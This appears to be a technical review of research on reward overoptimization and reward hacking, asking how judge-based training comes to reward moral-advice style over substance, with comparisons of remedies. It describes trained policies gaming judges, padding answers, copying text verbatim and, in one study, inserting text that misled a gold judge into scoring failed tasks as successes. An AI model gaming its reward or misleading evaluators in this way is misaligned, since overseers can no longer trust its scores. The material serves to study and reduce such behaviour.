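$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The constant $a$ controls the early gain and $b$ controls the later loss. Each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$.

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the best-of-n formula gives a gain of 1.6 at $d = 2$ and a peak of 2.5 at $d = 5$. By $d = 8$ the gain is back to 1.6, and at $d = 10$ quality is where it started. The proxy score, meanwhile, keeps rising roughly in proportion to $d$. (The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach $d = 5$.)

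The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gently because $\log d$ grows slowly. It returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, while the best-of-n curve returns at twice its own peak distance. But reinforcement learning moves a policy much further for the same gain, so a given $d$ doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then accurately predicted the gold score for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced overoptimization. A larger policy gained less from the training but overoptimized by about the same amount.

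*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve seen in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's preferences to stand in for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so a developer who corrects for one stylistic feature shouldn't expect the whole problem to disappear.

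Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They trained proxy reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise that gain by only about 41%. For their smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well, but both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns from more data.

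The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and did not train a policy. Approved example answers also differ from comparisons between answers, so the formula may not carry over to moral answers. It still gives a developer with a few hundred approved answers some reason to stop optimizing early.

### Does a style bonus make quality fall?

The curves show how quality changes, but not how the policy raises its score. The reward-hacking survey by Wang and colleagues treats long-windedness, sycophancy and made-up reasoning as complementary strategies that together widen the gap between score and quality. Style imitation is another such strategy, since a bonus for one stylistic feature was enough to make score and quality diverge in most of the CHERRL runs by Wang and colleagues.

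An error in the score doesn't have to lower quality, though. Suppose an answer's style bonus $b_i$ is independent of its substance $q_i$, and both follow bell curves. Selecting for a high total then selects partly for style, and Gao and colleagues show how the gain is divided:

$$\text{expected gain in substance} = \text{gain in score} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

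If substance and style vary equally, half of any rise in the score comes from better substance. Substance improves more slowly than the score, but it never falls. The result is similar when the errors are independent and confined to a narrow range.

Quality did fall in their experiments, so Gao and colleagues needed another explanation. They mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to score them higher, and optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

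Caveats often accompany careful thought, but adding one doesn't make a policy reason more carefully. Gao and colleagues expect the error from rewarding this kind of non-causal correlation to behave much like independent noise. If they are right, a policy that copies caveats would be worse than its score suggests, but not necessarily worse than before.

Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that if a judge adds the same constant to every score, the scores are wrong but the ranking is perfect, so optimising against them does no harm. A style bonus comes close to such a constant once every answer matches the exemplar's style, but it can still do harm before then.

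An invented example shows how. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers have the exemplar's style, which has nothing to do with their substance. The judge always prefers that style, and compares substance only between answers that match in style. This is the average gain in substance from letting the judge pick the best answer:

| Answers to choose from | Gain in substance (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
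| 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 |

With 30 answers to choose from, usually none has the style, so the judge picks the soundest. With 100 or 300, often only a few have the style, and the judge picks one of them even if they are all poor. With 10,000, about a hundred have the style, so the judge can again choose among them by substance. The style bonus here is far too large for the reassuring result about narrow errors to apply.

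This curve rises, falls and rises again, unlike either of Gao and colleagues' formulas. Wahi cites research on selection that also found a decline followed by improvement, as well as steady improvement, immediate decline, and a rise followed by a fall. Reinforcement learning might not show as clear a recovery, because answers that mention the nephew may have become rare by then.

### When style takes the place of the answer

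It is much easier to explain why rewarding style makes answers worse if the style uses up something the content needs, such as space. *Better Call Reward* trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. The model had to put its verdict on the last line, within a limit of 256 tokens, so the rewarded text took up space needed for the verdict.

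Answers grew until they reached the length limit, which cut them off before the verdict. The share of responses with a usable yes or no fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed, so the model always had an incentive to write more.

The model may not have become worse at law. When it gave a verdict, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. But the 65.7% comes from only about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set just one of five verdicts was right. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the model had learned to avoid giving a verdict or had reached the length limit before it could give one. Rerunning the trained model with a higher limit would help settle this.

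Citations rose only to 0.6 per response, so most of the visible change was in length. A moral exemplar's opening and caveat take up two sentences, which leaves plenty of room to discuss the nephew. If copying them displaces substance, it probably happens when answers are ranked and a polished answer that misses the point beats a plain one that addresses it.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, give the most detailed account of how score and quality diverge when a language model is the judge. Their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met.

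The policy was trained separately with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Both judges were compared with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In medicine, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%. In science, the figures were 75.8% and 92.1%.

A rising reward can mix real progress with wrongly awarded credit. To separate them, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the criteria for which the judge had just started to give credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so these figures are probably low:

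| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent gains in medicine eventually came from credit it didn't deserve. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise, so the problem wasn't limited to small models.

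In 36.0% of its mistakes, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer left unstated, and in the other 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. In Mara's case, a judge might credit an answer for "weighing the risk to others" because it contains warm language about everyone's needs. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

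Quality under the weak judge mostly levelled off. In medicine, the panel's reward for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The score on HealthBench, whose rubrics doctors wrote, showed a similar decline, from a peak of 0.293 at step 200 to 0.277 at step 450. The paper says the policy lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain, but the reported scores work out to about a fifth. Under the strong judge, the HealthBench score rose to 0.319 and stayed close to that.

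### A signal for when to stop

The weak judge's score didn't help in deciding when to stop, because it kept rising almost to the end. The panel was informative but expensive to run. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a signal in the policy's own probabilities.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then computed how probable those answers were under the same policy, with and without the rubric in the prompt:

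$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative, because an answer written to a rubric is less likely when the policy can't see the rubric. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the policy's answers without the rubric become more like its answers with it.

Within each of the four main runs, $\Delta$ followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and always peaked within 100 steps of it. In medicine with the weak judge, stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's reward across three sizes of policy, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the peak of the judge's score. The signal worked, but a developer who ignored it in these runs would have lost little.

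$\Delta$ might not detect style imitation. Suppose a developer put approved moral answers in the prompt instead of a rubric, and these examples mainly changed the style of the policy's answers. $\Delta$ would then approach zero as the policy learned that style, even if its reasoning did not improve.

### Better judging of an incomplete rubric

The strong judge's results look reassuring as long as the panel uses the rubric. In medicine, the rubric-based judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. These were their average ratings without it, on a scale from 1 to 7:

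| Quality | Untrained | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics contributed to overoptimization. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to errors and other things it should avoid. A policy can earn most of the points for content by saying more, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers contained more claims, including more false ones.

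Safety disclaimers are the closest parallel to moral caveats. The policy met 25.6% of the criteria for them before training and 60.4% afterwards, the largest rise of any category. A stock sentence about consulting a doctor can satisfy many of these criteria. The share of style and communication criteria it met rose only from 54.2% to 59.9%, so the policy didn't simply become more polished overall.

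The preference for the untrained model should be interpreted with some caution. Judges working without a rubric were told to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors. That is sensible for medicine, but it favours the model with shorter answers. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. The researchers checked the panel's marking of individual criteria against experts' marking, but no experts compared the trained and untrained models' answers.

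The overall rating still fell less under a strong judge than under a weak one. In medicine, it fell by about 1 point under the strong judge and 2.3 under the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.3 and 1.7. Each experiment ran only once, so the exact gaps could change.

Whether the strong judge's medical run counts as overoptimization therefore depends on which measure of quality is used as the reference. Quality kept improving according to the rubric but got worse according to the same models' overall impression. Developers who assess moral answers could face the same problem if their rubric rewards naming every affected person and adding suitable caveats but includes little about padding or a wrong verdict.

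### When the reference evaluator is misled too

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold once policies could manipulate the proxy, though they thought their own models were too weak to do so. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed something like this with a policy of only 8 billion parameters.

A later study updated the 2022 design for language-model judges. The gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others were trained on the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores, and reasoned before scoring. Each smaller judge then supplied the reward used to train policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

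The judges that scored immediately produced the usual overoptimization curve, in which the scores they gave climbed towards 9 while the gold judge's score rose and then fell sharply. Larger judges generally raised the peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it. Penalizing the policy's KL divergence from its starting point didn't prevent the fall either, nor did using rubrics written by the gold judge.

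With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that reasoned before judging, the gold score never declined. It increased slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. On a chart, this would look as if these judges had prevented overoptimization.

Liu and colleagues then read roughly 100 of the Llama policy's answers. In all of them, the policy had failed to do what the user asked and had added text that misled the judge into scoring the failure as a success. The gold judge's instructions already included safeguards against such tricks, and the judge still gave high marks after the researchers strengthened them several times.

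Testing on a separate benchmark with a different judge did not expose the trick either. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same small policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The two Qwen-based policies did less well there, so the trick's success depended partly on the starting model.

Ordinary accuracy tests of the judges would not have predicted these results. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers immediately agreed with the gold judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet the gold judge gave high scores to the policy trained with the smaller judge, while its scores for the policy trained with the larger one collapsed.

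Access to the gold judge's reasoning seems to have mattered. When smaller judges learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without that access, the gold judge's scores showed the usual rise and fall. One plausible explanation is that judges trained on the gold judge's reasoning also picked up its weaknesses, so a trick that worked on the small judge worked on the large one. Liu and colleagues didn't test this directly.

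A reference evaluator could miss style imitation for the same reason, even though the imitation requires no such tricks. A person would see within a few answers that the Llama policy wasn't doing the task, but a tactful reply to Mara that overlooks the nephew looks much more like good advice. If the judge and the reference evaluator both reward the tact, their scores can rise together.

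## Which changes to training reduce style imitation, and what do they cost?

A reference evaluator that, like the judge, favors tactful answers won't reveal style imitation, so it is safer to stop rewarding style. Stronger judges, co-trained judges and training on paraphrases each help somewhat. Other remedies change the reward, the criteria behind it or the way the judge reaches a verdict. The evidence for them comes mostly from general chat, medicine and science, and none comes from moral dilemmas.

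### Teaching a reward model what to ignore

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method meant to teach a reward model to ignore style. A language model lists the attributes that ought to determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites existing answers to make one of those attributes better or worse. Developers therefore don't have to list every stylistic feature that might mislead the reward model, a list that would never be complete.

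Each rewrite forms a "causal" pair with its original, and the label records which is better. In Mara's dilemma, the approved answer could be paired with a copy that leaves out the nephew. Both have the sympathetic opening and the closing caveat, so the reward model can distinguish them only by their substance.

Crome also uses "neutral" pairs, which place two answers under an unrelated question and count them as a tie. For example, the polished and blunt answers to Mara might both appear under a question about mending a bicycle. Neither helps with the bicycle, so a reward model that scores the polished one higher is responding to something irrelevant.

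The reward model turns the two answers' scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$, into a probability that the first is better:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

Training on a causal pair pushes this probability towards 1 for the better answer. Training on a neutral pair pushes it towards 0.5, which it reaches only when both answers get the same score. If a sympathetic opening earned the polished answer 3 extra points, the model would give that answer a 95% chance of being better advice about the bicycle. Training on the neutral pair would shrink the 3-point gap.

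On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4% over the alternatives (the paper's introduction also gives 4.5%), with gains of up to 13.2% on safety questions and 7.2% on reasoning. Crome also held up better on reWordBench, the altered questions and answers from Wu and colleagues, and chose better answers in best-of-n selection, even as n grew. These tests only cover ranking and selecting answers, so training a policy on Crome's scores for thousands of steps might still expose weaknesses that they miss.

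A reward model can correctly score the neutral pairs as ties by giving all irrelevant answers the same low score, while still giving relevant answers a bonus for style. Srivastava and colleagues also describe neutral pairs that keep the important content constant, which address this problem more directly.

Crome doesn't need an answer key, which makes it one of the better candidates for ethics. But it does need the right list of attributes, and models often list signs of thoughtfulness as well as moral considerations, as Zhu and Lazar found. If a model lists "acknowledges uncertainty", the causal pairs will train the reward model to reward caveats. For moral dilemmas, people should probably write the list and check that each "worse" answer really is worse. That checking would be a large part of the work, on top of generating the pairs and retraining the reward model.

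### Penalties that move the problem

It is much cheaper to penalise a feature that is already known to cause trouble. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did this for length, by changing the reward to

$$\tilde{R} = R - \lambda \cdot \frac{n}{100}$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 8$, a 300-token answer loses 24 points. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for 600 steps on general instructions with $\lambda$ at 0, 4 and 8, four times each.

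The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also began to express more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that the policy stops exploiting one feature and starts exploiting a related one.

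GRPO's normalisation can strengthen the push towards one style feature when the effect of another is removed, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores in a group. Suppose length, tone and substance affect the scores independently, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The total standard deviation is about 0.33, so an answer whose tone is one standard deviation better than average gains 0.3 in advantage. Removing the effect of length lowers the total to 0.14, and the same tone then gains 0.7. The push towards a confident tone more than doubles, although the judge scores that tone no higher than before.

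The push towards better substance has doubled too, so substitution isn't always harmful. The overconfidence may also have a simpler cause, since short answers have less room for hedges. The experiment doesn't establish how much each cause contributed. Either way, a developer should expect trouble. For example, a policy that loses points for "This is a painful position" might switch to "There is no easy answer here", or add a second caveat at the end.

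Ordinary tests of the reward would not reveal the switch. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a penalty that worked from one that moved the bias or overcorrected, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. The fixed set doesn't show which answers a policy will produce after optimising against the new reward.

They recommend optimising at least two policies against the corrected reward, by training or best-of-n selection, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. The published results for the 30 remedies they surveyed are too incomplete to rule out substitution in any of them, though the remedies may still have worked.

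#### A format penalty that encouraged copying

*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) reports a more extreme case in models that answer questions from supplied documents. The training reward used measures of word overlap, which are quick to compute, as substitutes for qualities that AI judges assess, such as faithfulness to the document. Nagori tested a format penalty and a cleaning step in every combination, with six matched runs. The rate of verbatim copying was 0.27 with cleaning alone and 0.99 with the penalty. One plausible reason is that copied text breaks few format rules and still earns full credit for overlap.

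On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, policies trained with the pipeline's standard trainer averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the untrained models, counting only answers that a policy stated itself. Across 12 retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.74). A judge without a reference answer would still rate the copied text as highly faithful. Because the accuracy figures compare trained with untrained models, they don't show how much the penalty lowered accuracy.

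Policies that gamed the judge by repeating the question inside tags kept their accuracy. Copying also did little damage when the policy gave its answer first, because the copied text then only cluttered the response. Similarly, in moral advice, a stock opening before a sound answer wastes only a few seconds of Mara's time. That doesn't justify an aggressive penalty, which might produce something worse.

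#### Lists of penalties and removable weights

If new habits replace old ones, the penalties could change too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes a list of penalties that a model keeps updating. A judge checks each answer against every penalty on the list. Before a new penalty is added, another prompt compares it with the existing ones and rejects it if it overlaps, because overlapping penalties would punish one behaviour several times. This method needs no answer key, but someone or something must recognise each new habit as a fault, which is easy when "galactic" appears in every story but hard when the habit is adding a tactful caveat.

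Penalising detected faults can also teach a policy to commit faults that the detector misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative called GRAFT in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. When a monitor flags an answer, GRAFT confines the resulting weight updates to a separate set of parameters, so that the model learns the bad behaviour there. They remove those parameters after training. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented reward hacks, including ones the monitors couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task.

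GRAFT would be attractive for reducing style imitation because a monitor that flags near-copies of an exemplar's opening is easy to build and needs no answer key. But good answers use such openings too. If the monitor flagged an answer that opened like the exemplar and also protected the nephew, the model could learn both behaviors in the parameters that the developer deletes.

### Paying for style only when the substance is right

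A developer may want to keep some reward for good presentation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a model that collected points for format while failing the problem. The problem was that the reward added the two together. The remedy is to multiply, so that format counts only if the answer is correct:

$$s = c\,(1 + b)$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is the style bonus. A wrong answer scores 0 however well it is presented. Damani and colleagues used this kind of gate, giving the judge's score only to program fixes that passed the tests.

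The gate requires almost no extra work where an answer key or a test exists. Mara's dilemma has neither, so $c$ would have to come from a judge that checks, for example, whether the answer considers everyone at risk. A judge as lenient as the weak one that Mahmoud and colleagues used might pass the polished answer, which would then receive its bonus.

The bonus also needs to stay small. When every answer in a group passes, only style separates their rewards, and GRPO's normalisation turns even a slight difference in style into a strong training signal.

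### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep changing the reward during training rather than correcting it. They point out that a rubric normally stays fixed throughout training and that generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across prompts. A policy can learn to satisfy that criterion wherever it appears by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content.

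At each training step, Rubric Dropout removes a random part of each rubric and scores the answers on what remains:

$$\tilde{R}(y) = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k(y)}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

For criterion $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, $s_k(y)$ is 1 if the judge marks answer $y$ as meeting it and 0 otherwise, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion is in use at that step and 0 otherwise. Each step uses at least three criteria. All answers to a prompt are graded on the same criteria, since their scores would not be comparable otherwise.

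Yang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the policy's answers to questions from separate benchmarks. With the full rubric, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept climbing to 72%. The table gives Claude's average scores over steps 400 to 600:

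| Policy and subject | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the 8B policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. By then, the full-rubric policy's answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer ran to the length limit. Dropout still helped when the researchers extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the data.

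The best scores during training were much closer. In medicine, the 8B policy peaked at 31.2 with the full rubric and 31.5 with half of it dropped, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would gain little from dropout. Finding that moment takes a judge like Claude, which cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, whereas dropout adds no judge calls. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences in the table could be chance.

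The medical criteria about awareness of context are probably the closest equivalent to noticing the child in the car when giving moral advice. With half the criteria dropped, the 8B policy met 44.0% of the context criteria, up from 31.3%, while its result on communication hardly changed. But the 4B policy's result on context stayed level with half the criteria dropped and fell from 34.0% to 26.7% with 30% dropped.

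#### Why dropping criteria might help

Dropout does not make a style criterion worth less on average. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, the expected lead of every answer over its group shrinks by the same factor, $1-f$, and GRPO's normalisation cancels that out. What changes is the noise in an answer's lead:

$$\text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Here $\delta_k$ is how far the answer's mark on criterion $k$ is above the group's average. Two answers might each lead their group by 1 point, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria that contribute 0.25 each. With $f = 0.5$, both leads average 0.5, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second only 0.25. Training therefore gets a less reliable signal from answers whose lead depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established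 mechanism.

By the same calculation, dropout has a drawback for moral dilemmas. In Mara's case, one consideration decides the matter, so a blunt answer that notices the nephew may score highest in its group because of that criterion alone. Dropout would make that answer's reward as noisy as the reward for a trick. A developer could exempt decisive criteria from dropout, but someone would have to identify them.

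Overlapping criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria all reward clear layout, dropping each with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. Block Dropout, a second version, groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It beat ordinary dropout in both subjects at every model size.

Dropping more criteria doesn't always help. With 60% of them dropped, the 8B policy's medical score was half a point lower than with the full rubric, probably because too little of the rubric remained. POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria that currently separate the answers, did worse still, scoring 27.0 against 28.2 for the unchanged rubric.

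Dropout needs a rubric but no answer key. Another method that varies the rubric has shown some promise in fiction, which can't have an answer key. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) combines a curriculum of rubrics with rewards from pairwise comparisons. Stories from a model trained this way scored 7.52 on a measure of repeated phrases, compared with 11.51 for the untrained model and 13.58 for a model trained on ordinary rubric scores. Less repetition is a good sign, but it doesn't guarantee a good story.

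### Would changing the exemplars work in the same way?

A developer could show the judge a few randomly chosen exemplars at each step, much as Yang and colleagues rotate criteria. Their experiments had no exemplars and so didn't test this, but their results on overlapping criteria suggest that rotation would do little about a habit that nearly all the exemplars share. If 90% of the approved answers end on a caveat, a random set of four will include none that do only about once in 10,000 draws. Rotation could still weaken a habit found in one exemplar, such as the exact words "This is a painful position".

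Restyling the exemplars could reduce style imitation more than dropout, which doesn't change the average bonus a style earns. The developer would write each exemplar in several styles and pick one style at random for each training step, using it for every answer in a group. If a sympathetic opening gains 3 points when the judge is shown polished exemplars and loses 3 when it is shown blunt ones, its average bonus would be zero.

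This works only if the judge's stylistic preference comes from the exemplars. If the opening still earns 1 extra point when the judge is shown blunt exemplars, the average bonus is 2, and training will keep reinforcing the opening. The rescoring test for frozen judges would detect this before training.

The main expense is having people check that the rewritten exemplars keep their substance.

### Having the judge answer first

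A judge that reads a fluent answer before thinking about the question may accept it too readily. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) examines training in which a model learns from its own verdicts without a reference answer. This training assumes that the model's verdict on an answer it has been shown tracks whether that answer is correct. Zhou argues that this assumption fails for structural reasons.

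In answer-first judging, the judge solves the problem and commits to its result before comparing it with the policy's. If the judge gets 41 on a maths problem, a well-explained 43 doesn't match, and the explanation can't change the judge's result. This can take little extra compute, because the judge needs to solve each problem only once for a whole group of answers.

The method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges without a reference answer struggled to assess correctness on questions they couldn't answer themselves. If the judge commits to a wrong answer, it will reject the right one and reward answers that share its mistake.

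Debate gives another model the job of finding faults. Two models defend opposing answers, and a judge decides which one wins. If one of them defended the polished answer to Mara, its opponent would only have to point out that the answer leaves out the small boy her father drives to school. An opponent has every incentive to find omissions like this, which a single judge is likely to overlook.

But the debaters are competing to persuade, so their speeches could bring back the style bonus. Debate also takes several extra generations for every comparison. Researchers have tested it mainly on questions with known answers, where they can count how often the side with the correct answer wins.

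Adding more judges is a simpler change, but it works only if they make different mistakes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* notes that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, partly because their members share errors. It also distinguishes hacks tied to a particular answer, which stay within the training set, from hacks tied to a form of answer, which spread beyond it. A copied opening is a form of answer, so it belongs to the kind that spreads, and five judges that all reward it would offer little protection.

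Better instructions for the judge are cheaper than any of these changes. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judges. Before any correction, style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while bias towards an answer's position was at most 0.04. With a combination of corrections, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per evaluation, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% at about $0.015. At 56 judgements per prompt, as in the experiment on moral arguments, each prompt would cost about 6 cents with Gemini or 84 cents with Claude. Soumik tested only judging, and training would push a policy towards exploiting whatever bias remained.

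### What could stand in for correctness?

Answer-first judging requires the judge to commit to something. In ethics, a verdict is a poor choice because it would make the judge's own opinion the standard for questions on which reasonable people differ. The judge could instead commit to a list of considerations and how much each matters. For Mara, the list would include the danger to the boy, her father's right to manage his own health, and the chance that a doctor finds something harmless. Zhu and Lazar's results suggest that even small models can write such a list. But checking four paragraphs of advice against a list is harder than comparing two numbers, such as 41 and 43, and a lenient judge could still count "everyone's needs" as a reference to the nephew.

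Another substitute is agreement with people. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a calibrated probability as the reward, so answers given 70% should be right about 70% of the time. Training a policy with 1.7 billion parameters on questions with an answer key produced no reward hacking. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and longer answers did not receive higher rewards. For moral questions, the reward could be the predicted share of informed readers who would find an answer sound. If those readers overrate tactful answers, an accurately calibrated judge will overrate them too.

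People's reasons may be more useful for training judges than their verdicts. *RightDiff* (2026) trains judges to compare two answers, and rewards them both for choosing the right winner and for finding the differences that reference explanations identify. A judge trained on verdicts alone earned about as much reward for its choices over 200 steps, but its reasons matched the reference explanations less and less. It was relying on surface cues, which worked on simple benchmarks but failed on harder ones.

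Judges also exploit flaws in their rewards, so the details of the reward design matter. When *RightDiff* added the two rewards together, a judge could pick the wrong winner and still earn credit for plausible commentary. Judges listed too many differences when there was no limit on the number. A vague remark could also count as several matches unless each stated difference could match only one reference point.

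For moral exemplars, this would mean asking the people who approve an answer to write down why. One sentence could make clear whether they approved the reply to Mara for its sympathetic opening or for protecting the boy. They would have to explain their choice for every exemplar, and ideally also for a rejected answer beside it. They would sometimes disagree about the reasons.
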